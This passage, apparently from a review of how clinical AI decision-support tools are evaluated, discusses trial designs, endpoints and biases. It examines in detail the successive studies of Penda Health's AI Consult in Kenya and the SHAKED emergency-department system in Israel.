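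The cancer trial measured both process and outcomes. The process was a conversation, which the researchers hoped would lead to care that patients wanted. Manz and colleagues found no significant change in deaths in hospital, intensive care in the last 30 days of life or enrolment in hospice. Cancer drug treatment in the last 14 days of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. They report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.25 for this change, but the raw percentages give 0.70. The control period had only 24 such cases, so the large adjusted effect depends heavily on the statistical model. The researchers did not measure patients' mood or quality of life, which earlier work suggests these conversations can improve.

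Sometimes the best result for a patient outcome is no change. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (2024) reports a trial in 59 US hospitals. In 29 of them, doctors received education, feedback and prompts that showed a patient's estimated risk of a resistant infection when they ordered antibiotics. The other 30 continued their routine efforts to limit unnecessary antibiotics. According to ACP JournalWise, doctors at hospitals with the prompts used fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics, with no difference in patients' length of stay or admission to intensive care. The benefit appears in the process measure, antibiotic use, and the outcomes provide some reassurance that giving narrower drugs did not make patients worse.

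This trial mainly changed what doctors prescribed, so a physician commenting on ACP JournalWise was generous in praising it as one of the few of its kind to affect important patient outcomes.

Time is another possible endpoint. In the ALLIANCE trial (2026), researchers randomised physicians to diagnose rheumatology cases with their usual resources or with Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the 82 physicians came from seven hospitals in two countries. The share of cases in which their first-choice diagnosis was right rose from 22.2% before they consulted anything to 33.3% with the tool, and from 23.3% to 35.0% with usual resources. Physicians with the tool took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

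The tool saved almost two minutes per case but did not make diagnoses more accurate. Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, the trial's registration, describes the trial's purpose as testing whether the tool improves diagnostic performance. To show instead that the tool is as accurate and faster, researchers have to decide in advance how much loss of accuracy they would accept, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger loss. A result of "no significant difference" doesn't do this. The physicians also worked on standardised written cases, so the trial could not show whether the tool would also save time in a clinic.

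Trials can use death as an endpoint if they are large enough. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. The software warned physicians about patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death, and the trial met its primary outcome.

### The tool as offered, or the tool as used

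Researchers can offer a tool and let clinicians decide whether to open it, or they can require every clinician to read and answer its advice. A trial of optional use shows what a hospital can expect if it installs the software. If there is no benefit, the cause could be poor advice or low uptake. A trial of required use tests whether the advice helps when clinicians read it, but a benefit doesn't show whether a hospital's own staff would use the tool.

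Dean and colleagues tested the effect of offering the tool. Emergency clinicians used it for 67% of eligible patients overall, but for only 36% at the ten smaller rural hospitals. The researchers counted every patient treated after the planned start date in the tool group, whether or not the doctor had used the tool. This intention-to-treat analysis preserves the comparison the trial was designed to make.

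Comparing patients whose clinicians used a tool with those whose clinicians did not can mislead. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised study from 2026, made this comparison for software that warned staff about ward patients at high risk. Of 2,906 patients who triggered an alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. The researchers called these patients the AI-guided group and the rest the usual-care group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the AI-guided group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the usual-care group (about 31).

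Staff chose which patients to reassess, so the groups may have differed from the start. A patient who had a cardiac arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone could respond, might also have been counted as usual care, which would make usual care look worse than it was. The study adjusted statistically for differences between patients, but it could adjust only for what the hospital recorded. Randomly hiding half of the alerts would have avoided both problems.

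When a trial offers clinicians a tool but they don't always open it, researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of using it by dividing the average benefit across all patients by the share of cases in which clinicians opened it. This calculation assumes that the tool had no effect in the other cases, which is false if clinicians apply what they learned from the tool to those patients.

### What before-and-after studies leave open

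When a hospital switches on a tool everywhere at once, the simplest study compares the months before with the months after. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, note that most earlier studies of electronic warning scores used this design, and that other events happening at the same time may strongly distort the results.

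A 2026 study of automated rapid-response alerts illustrates the problem. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes 11 New Jersey hospitals that used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that software recalculates every 15 minutes. When a patient reached the highest-risk category, the software notified a rapid-response team of critical-care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the alerts began, and the share of stays in which staff called the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

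The odds of death fell by 24% based on the raw percentages and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so some of the raw fall came from differences between the patients. The patients may also have differed in ways that the records did not capture.

The mix of patients classed as high-risk could also have changed. The index uses vital signs and nurses' assessments, and the hospitals trained staff as part of the programme. Suppose 231 of every 1,000 high-risk patients died before the change. If nurses then recorded observations more often, an extra 200 patients with a 5% risk of death might cross the threshold. The death rate would fall to 241 out of 1,200, or 20.1%, although nobody's chance of survival had changed. There is no evidence that this happened, but this kind of comparison can't rule it out without further checks.

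The researchers say the benefit probably came from staff education, greater awareness, on-screen alerts and automatic calls working together, so the study can't show what the software contributed. The hospital group tried the system at its main hospital and then introduced it at the other ten. If the group had randomised the order in which those ten adopted it, it could have run a stepped-wedge trial of the whole programme at little extra cost.

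Triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, gives a second example. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, from 2026, compared the AI system Infermedica with two established triage scales, including the Manchester Triage System, at a busy public hospital in Istanbul. Over 23 days in 2024, the researchers randomly selected 18,000 adults from about 69,000 visits. The odds of death with Infermedica were 0.39 times the odds with the Manchester system (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

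Random selection makes the sample resemble the hospital's patients as a whole, but only random assignment would make the groups under each system resemble each other. The paper describes the study as prospective and comparative, not as a randomised trial. The confidence interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it accounts only for chance, not for sicker patients ending up in one group. Triage mainly changes how soon a patient sees a doctor, so a 61% fall in the odds of death is a reason to check whether the groups were similar before crediting the software. The hospital normally used a three-colour system instead of the Manchester scale, so beating that scale would not show that the AI was better than usual care.

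Seasonal differences can also distort a before-and-after comparison. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, an economic evaluation from three US emergency departments, studied a tool that recommends an urgency level to the triage nurse, gives reasons, and leaves the nurse free to disagree. The researchers compared the 180 days before the tool's introduction with the 180 days after it. These periods cover opposite halves of the year, so the winter flu season may fall in only one of them.

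### Stronger designs without randomisation

An interrupted time series uses many measurements before and after a tool is introduced, so researchers can check whether care was already improving. If guideline prescribing had been rising by one percentage point a month for a year and kept rising at that rate after the tool arrived, the tool probably did nothing, even though average prescribing would be higher than before. *Improving antibiotic prescribing for adults with community acquired pneumonia* (Buising, Thursky and colleagues, 2008) tracked prescribing at a Melbourne hospital through a baseline period, a period of educational visits to doctors and a period with a computerised tool, to test whether the software achieved more than the teaching alone. The design can't rule out that another change in the same month as the tool's introduction caused an improvement.

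A comparison group helps separate a tool's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. In a method called difference-in-differences, researchers subtract the change in a group without the tool from the change in the group with it. If deaths fall from 8% to 6% on wards with an alert and from 7% to 6% on similar wards without one, the estimated effect is one percentage point, not two. This estimate is right only if the two sets of wards would otherwise have changed by the same amount. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes two examples. A Canadian study of the CHARTwatch deterioration alert compared 13,649 general-medicine admissions with 8,470 admissions to other medical units that did not have it. The other study compared 94 US nursing homes whose record system included an AI feature with 124 that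 used the same system without it.

Many alerts have a cut-off score, so researchers can use regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups are nearly identical, but only the first triggers the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this method to the same Epic index that the New Jersey hospitals used. It reports that the alert programme reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points among 9,938 patients at one academic centre. The result strictly applies only to patients near the cut-off, who may benefit more or less than the sickest patients.

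In that study, an escalation meant a call to the rapid-response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest, and fewer escalations were better. In New Jersey, the programme was meant to increase calls to the team. A hospital comparing the two studies by team calls would conclude that the index had opposite effects. Team calls are therefore a poor endpoint for a tool meant to prompt them, and deaths or cardiac arrests are easier to interpret.

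### How trials report what they did

CONSORT is a checklist for reporting trials, and SPIRIT is a checklist for writing trial protocols. In 2020, an international group published extensions of both for trials of AI, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI. Researchers who follow them specify the software version, how the software received its data, what happened when data were missing or poor, how people used the output and how errors were analysed. Without the version number, a hospital can't tell whether the product it is buying is the one in the trial. Rossetti and colleagues (2024) used CONSORT and its extensions for AI, cluster and pragmatic trials to report the CONCERN trial in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*.

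Cluster-randomised trials remain a small part of the evidence on AI. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials in real care, including tools used by patients, and listed four as cluster-randomised. Forty trials had a positive result, nine were neutral, four were mixed and one was negative.

Counting positive trials in this way gives a small study of a patient app the same weight as a large hospital trial, and unfavourable trials are less likely to appear in journals. The reviewers also considered the investigators' own interpretation when they classified each trial's result. The 15 trials of tools that predict risks or support decisions had mixed results, and Ceccarelli and colleagues concluded that success depended on how well the tool fitted into clinicians' work.

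## What did successive studies of one tool in Kenya find?

AI Consult, the language-model tool at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, is one of the few decision-support tools that researchers have studied all the way from stored records to a randomised trial. The benefits they found shrank as they moved from measuring what clinicians wrote to measuring what happened to patients.

Penda is a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after three years of training, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda wanted a tool to catch their mistakes.

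### Two versions and three signals

Penda introduced version 1 in February 2024 as a button in the electronic record. A clinician who wanted advice pressed the button and chose a type of feedback, such as a short summary or a management plan. The software then sent the visit's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Version 2, which arrived in January 2025, does not wait for a request. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another, the software sends GPT-4o everything entered so far. The clinician then sees one of three signals:

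- **Green:** a tick, meaning the model has no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell, meaning a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up about a serious concern, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. They can still leave their decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In an early plan, the model would have checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the treatment, and changing it was awkward. Penda added the green tick because clinicians kept waiting to see whether a warning was coming. It also loosened the rules for red alerts, which had been appearing too often when a patient's history was incomplete.

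The studies cover different versions and make different comparisons:

| Study | Data from | What researchers tested | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake study | February to October 2024 | Version 1 | Nothing |
| Safety review | July to September 2024 | Version 1 | The clinician's notes before the advice |
| Comparison of visits | January to April 2025 | Version 2 | Clinicians without the tool |
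| Randomised trial | April to July 2025 | Version 2 | Clinicians without the tool |
| Written cases | July to August 2025 | Five other language models | Doctors working alone |

### Written cases

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why people expected a tool like AI Consult to work, though it did not test AI Consult itself. It used 507 cases that Kenyan nurses had written about problems in their own clinics. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, answered the cases, as did 51 Kenyan doctors, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told who had written them.

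The models scored higher than the doctors on nine of the eleven measures. For following medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The doctors did worst at including critical information, where they averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68.

Part of this gap comes from the task. The researchers asked the doctors to advise a nurse as they would at work, but told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. The doctors wrote a median of 100 words by hand, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Marks for completeness may have favoured the longer answers, as in the NOHARM trial. Some of the physicians could probably also tell from the length which answers came from a model.

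Mwaniki and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a measure of real clinical performance. The study included no clinical officers and did not test whether a model's help improved anyone's advice. At most, it shows that language models contain knowledge that would be useful in a Kenyan clinic.

### What clinicians did with version 1's advice

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had asked version 1 for its most detailed feedback. The physicians compared the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final record.

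They judged that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines. In 3.4% of visits, the model made something up or misread the notes. For example, it expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition".

In 917 visits (62%), the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice. Some of those notes needed no change, but in 362 visits the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan even though the model had given helpful guidance about it.

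The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The harmful advice appeared in the final record in 67 of the 115 visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Penda's follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

The advice also led clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of the 547 visits where their first notes contained a safety concern. The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but the detailed results list 67 as fully and 51 as partly mitigated. Per 1,000 visits, clinicians made about 80 plans safer after the advice, and about 46 final records contained harmful advice.

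Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. The two percentages may not measure the same behaviour. When the researchers re-examined the cases with major concerns, they found that in many, the model's advice agreed with a mistake already in the notes. If an officer had prescribed the wrong drug and the advice supported it, the drug would stay in the record, and the advice could count as adopted without changing the officer's decision. Helpful advice about a mistake counted as adopted only if the officer changed the plan.

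The review had no comparison group, and clinicians may have asked for advice mainly about harder cases. It provides reasonable evidence of how often version 1 gave bad advice, but much weaker evidence of whether the tool improved care.

### Who asked for advice

Version 1 of Penda's tool could help only clinicians who pressed a button to use it. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, counted how often staff did so in its first eight months. Use rose from 4% of visits to 47%, and averaged 21.7% over the whole period (56,050 of 258,106 visits).

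The clinicians who used the tool seemed to like it. They rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. But the safety review, which covered three of the same months, found that most consultations with the tool led to no change in the notes, so the ratings were a poor guide to whether the advice affected care.

The researchers also interviewed 42 staff members. Some clinicians used the tool for most of their work, while others used it only for complex cases or to confirm a decision. If a case looked familiar, they might not consult it. This is reasonable if their confidence is justified, but a clinician who is confidently wrong will not consult it either. Staff also complained about slow internet, recommendations for drugs they could not get in Kenya, and the model mistaking a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

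Obong’o and colleagues concluded that developers should look for alternatives to making clinicians ask for help. Version 2 removed that step.

### The 2025 comparison of almost 40,000 visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, choosing them at random within each clinic. The model also ran for the other clinicians but hid its signals, as in a silent trial, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received.

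To count errors, the researchers took a random sample of 5,666 visits and gave the notes to 108 physicians from around the world, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians did not know that the study was about a tool or which clinicians had it. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error.

The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors. A negative number in an interval means more errors with the tool.

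| Type of error | First month | 1 March to 18 April, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% fewer (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% fewer (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% fewer (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% fewer (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% fewer (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% fewer (6.8 to 18.3) |

The study's main results, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, come from the later period. They correspond to one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

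### What the coaching did

During the first month, clinicians with the tool were only slightly less likely than the others to finish a visit with a red alert unresolved. Penda reviewed the alerts and found that most were sound. It then had respected colleagues at each clinic explain how they used the tool, had managers coach individuals, and gave each clinician with the tool their own rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to 20% in the group with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% in the group that couldn't see the alerts.

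The coaching probably helped, but how much can't be measured from this study. During the first month, Penda also found that the software had become too slow to give advice in time, and rebuilt the code so that answers took under three seconds on average. Clinicians were also getting used to the tool. Randomly assigning half of the clinicians who had the tool to receive coaching would have separated the effect of coaching from these other changes.

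The share of visits in which the model's first response was red also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues think this suggests that the tool taught clinicians to avoid common errors. Some clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag.

### How far the error counts can be trusted

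The physicians who counted the errors saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 for the others. A diagnosis can look better when the clinician has written down more of the reasons for it, even if the patient gets the same care. Longer notes can't explain all of the improvement, because the physicians also found fewer unsuitable medicines in the group with the tool. But the largest improvement was in history-taking, the category that depends most on what the clinician writes down.

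Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so the modest agreement is less reason for caution than OpenAI's involvement. The company funded the study, employed several of its authors, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

The study did not find that patients did better with the tool. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain the difference, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

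Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of good care. Those who received a medicine the physicians judged unsuitable were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who received only suitable ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Some people with a viral cough want an antibiotic and may go to another clinic if a clinician correctly refuses.

Two of the patients in Penda's safety reports died, one in each group, and the model had raised red alerts in both cases. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician could not see the alerts because of the study's design. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool, but early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably. Penda judged that both deaths might have been preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the advice, but two cases can't show that the tool saves lives.

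### The randomised trial

Four days after that comparison ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) began a trial at all 16 clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use the electronic record with version 2 and 51 to use the record alone. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

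The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with the same unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians then reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

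The researchers analysed 9,347 patients, excluding those they could not reach and those who had seen several officers. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

### How the raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions

The raw and adjusted results seem to contradict each other. The failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, for an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 means that the odds of failure were 23% lower with it.

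This can happen when the two groups have different shares of their patients at each clinic. Suppose that one clinic treats sicker patients than another, and that the tool reduces failures at both:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

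The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall because half of the patients in its group were at the clinic where failures are common, compared with a quarter of the other group. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis removes the distortion by comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the results.

The real trial had this kind of imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and for the individual officer, because some officers have more failures than others whatever tools they use. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, though each was very imprecise.

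The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but it is imprecise. There were only 196 failures among 103 officers, about two each, which is too few to show much about how officers differ. The interval runs from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a small increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to 1 more.

### Better notes, similar decisions

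Expert reviewers also rated the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness, and chance is very unlikely to explain any of the three. The University of Birmingham titled its public announcement of the trial *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, based on results like these rather than the main outcome.

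The researchers also counted specific decisions, and there they found little sign of improvement:

| Decision | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics used or withheld correctly in patients with a fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| High blood pressure newly diagnosed in adults | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) |
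| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) |

All these differences could be due to chance, and several of the groups are small. Still, if the tool had greatly improved officers' decisions, some of these figures should have been better with it. The tool may have improved what officers wrote more than what they did, or it may have improved decisions about conditions that the researchers did not count separately.

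Officers with the tool spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, and the language model cost $0.04 per patient. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, but in the earlier comparison clinicians with the tool took about three minutes longer.

### The 1,000 red alerts

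The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the model's advice as safe and appropriate in about 92% of them (definitely in 494 and mostly in 424). They were neutral about 40 and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, 11 of them clearly.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's choice clinically justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Officers followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 cases, so at least 289 of the unjustified choices were to follow it in part. An officer might, for example, order the test that the model recommended but keep the unsuitable drug.

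An override log would have missed this, because it would probably have counted a partial response as acceptance.

### Why patients did not do measurably better

The trial rules out a large benefit on its main outcome with reasonable confidence. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and a halving lies just outside the confidence interval. There are several possible reasons they found no clear benefit, and more than one may apply.

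The tool may have no effect on treatment failure. Most patients had infections and other short illnesses, which often get better whatever the clinician does. In the earlier comparison, physicians found a treatment error in about half of all visits, yet only about 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure. The two studies defined their measures differently, but most errors physicians see in notes evidently do not lead to a failure within two weeks. Preventing some of them would have little effect on the trial's main outcome.

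The benefit may also be real but too small for this trial to detect. If treatment failures fell by 16%, as diagnostic errors did in the earlier comparison, the rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.68%. With the researchers' own allowance for clustering, a trial would need about 83,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. This trial had fewer than 10,000, so it would probably have missed it.

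Two weeks may have been too short to show a benefit. Good control of blood pressure or diabetes prevents strokes and kidney disease years later, which a telephone call on day 14 could not detect. But officers with the tool did not diagnose high blood pressure or start treatment more often, and any later benefit would have to come through these steps. They also classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50%, against 54% without the tool). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model identified some of these patients as already having diabetes, which would be an improvement, but they don't show that this happened.

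Officers often did not act on the model's advice. They could ignore it, and the trial added no incentives to use it. In the 2025 comparison, diagnosis and treatment had improved clearly only while Penda was coaching its staff and ranking them against each other. The review of red alerts supports this explanation, since officers fully followed only a fifth of the advice, which was nearly always sound. The review does not prove that following the advice would have prevented treatment failures.

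The clinics may already have been too good for the tool to help much. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and an older rule-based system had raised its compliance with guidelines from 40%, the national average, to over 90% within a year. The trial team suggests that the same tool might help more in clinics with less support. That is plausible, but Penda still had plenty of room to improve by other measures. In the safety review of version 1, physicians found a safety concern in 37% of the clinicians' first notes.

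The comparison group may also have already learned from the tool. Every Penda clinician could use version 1 in 2024, and about half used version 2 until four days before the trial. The trial drew its officers from the same clinics, so many of those assigned to work without the tool had probably used it for weeks or months. If they kept the habits they had learned, the trial measured the benefit of continuing to use AI Consult, which may be smaller than the benefit of starting.

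### What a larger trial would need

Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing evidence than treatment failure, but they are rare in primary care. They occurred in 14 patients whose officers had the tool and 17 whose officers did not. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, which is compatible with a large benefit or serious harm. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious event that the tool had caused. They call the tool safe in the abstract, but say in the body of the paper that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

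The sponsor asked two outside academics how many more patients the trial would need to detect a modest difference in these rare events. They estimated more than 100,000, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

Penda sees about 400,000 patients a year, so it would take roughly three months to see 100,000. The trial enrolled only about 800 a week, partly because its staff had to get each patient's consent and then phone them twice. A trial that took admissions and deaths from routine records could enrol patients much faster, if the records were complete. It would also need many more officers, because outcomes are clustered by officer.

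A trial could also enrol patients who are more likely to get worse. If 10% of patients had a treatment failure instead of 2%, a trial could detect the same 16% reduction with about 15,000 patients instead of 83,000. Penda could run such a trial among patients such as infants with a fever or adults with several illnesses, though the result would apply only to similar patients.

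## What changes after weeks, months and years of use?

The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for twelve weeks, but clinicians can go on adapting to a tool for much longer than that. A result from its first week may therefore differ from one measured a year later. At least six processes can cause the difference:

| Process | What happens | Effect on later results |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Clinicians try the tool out of curiosity, then lose interest | Worse |
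| Learning | Clinicians get quicker with the tool and better at judging when it helps | Better |
| Alert fatigue | Staff who get many alerts, most of them false, start to ignore correct ones too | Worse |
| Growing reliance | Clinicians check the tool's output less often | Faster work, with better or worse decisions depending on how often the tool is right |
| Loss of skill | Clinicians get worse at doing the task without the tool | Worse whenever the tool is off or wrong |
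| Changes to the work | Managers add coaching, move a cut-off or reassign tasks | Either |

Several of these changes can happen at once and cancel out. Suppose a tool saves doctors five minutes per use and they use it for 68% of patients, an average saving of 3.4 minutes per patient. If they then learn to save ten minutes per use but use it for only 30% of patients, the average is 3.0 minutes. The average has hardly changed, although the doctors' skill with the tool and their willingness to use it have both changed a great deal.

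Loss of skill can make a tool look more useful. If a doctor finds a disease in 28% of patients without a tool and 33% with it, the tool adds 5 percentage points. If the doctor's unassisted rate later drops to 22% and the assisted rate stays at 33%, the tool adds 11 points, but patients are no better off than before.

### Four weeks with SHAKED

SHAKED is a decision-support system, built on several language models, that doctors use in the emergency department of Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel. According to Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), it combines a patient's history with new test results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and ranks requests for scans by urgency. Doctors can also ask it about a patient's record.

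*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week early live evaluation, published in *Nature Medicine*, that followed the DECIDE-AI guideline. The researchers tracked 1,138 patients in two emergency units working in parallel, one with SHAKED and one without. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events.

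Those safety figures are good but imprecise. One poor output in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. If half of the patients were in the unit with the tool, finding no adverse events among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 190.

Doctors' uptake of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each extra hour on shift also cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who opened the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

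Yesil attributes the decline to tiredness. That may be right, but the odds ratio measures hours worked, and other things also change during a shift. The department may get busier, or doctors may take over patients whom a colleague has already assessed. Hours on shift also can't explain the fall over the four weeks, unless doctors were working later into their shifts by the end. That fall could reflect fading novelty, or doctors learning which patients the tool was useful for. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which is some sign of selective use.

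Consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077). That P value implies a confidence interval from about 20 minutes shorter to 1 minute longer, so a useful reduction in consultation time is still possible. The trial gave no sign that patients left the department sooner, as they stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

### The claim of an hour saved

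In July 2026, SHAKED's developers gave a much more favourable account. They said that in six months of use in the adult and children's emergency departments, the system had cut the time needed to admit patients by one hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. Technion UK reports both figures without the number of patients or a comparison group.

The four-week trial does not support the first claim. If 30% of patients were admitted and each left the department an hour sooner, the average stay would fall by 18 minutes, or 0.3 hours, unless other patients waited longer. But the trial's two averages were the same to the nearest tenth of an hour. The 25-minute claim is in the same direction as the trial's 9.4 minutes but is too large to fit the trial's data well. The developers may have been describing different patients, since their figures include children and cover a longer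 period. They could also have compared the department with its own past, in which case a quieter season or extra staff could have shortened the waits.

The developers also described individual patients. One young woman seemed to be having a stroke until the system showed that she had undergone a complex dental procedure two weeks earlier, and a specialist then diagnosed acute gum inflammation. For a four-month-old girl with a broken thigh, the system retrieved an earlier visit for a different injury, which raised the suspicion of abuse. Idit Pasternak, who runs the children's emergency department, said that without the system the doctors would certainly have consulted a specialist and held a team discussion. They might therefore have reached the same conclusion later. These cases show that the system can find something relevant in an old record, but judging how often it does so would also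 require counting the warnings that did not help.

The hospital has registered an evaluation that may provide better evidence. The registration, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, sets a target of 20,000 participants, with length of stay as the primary outcome. But the study is an observational cohort comparing care with and without the AI in two wings, so even with a large sample, a difference between the wings could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. The registration also includes an analysis of past records, so some of the 20,000 may be patients whose doctors could not use SHAKED.

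### Use after three months

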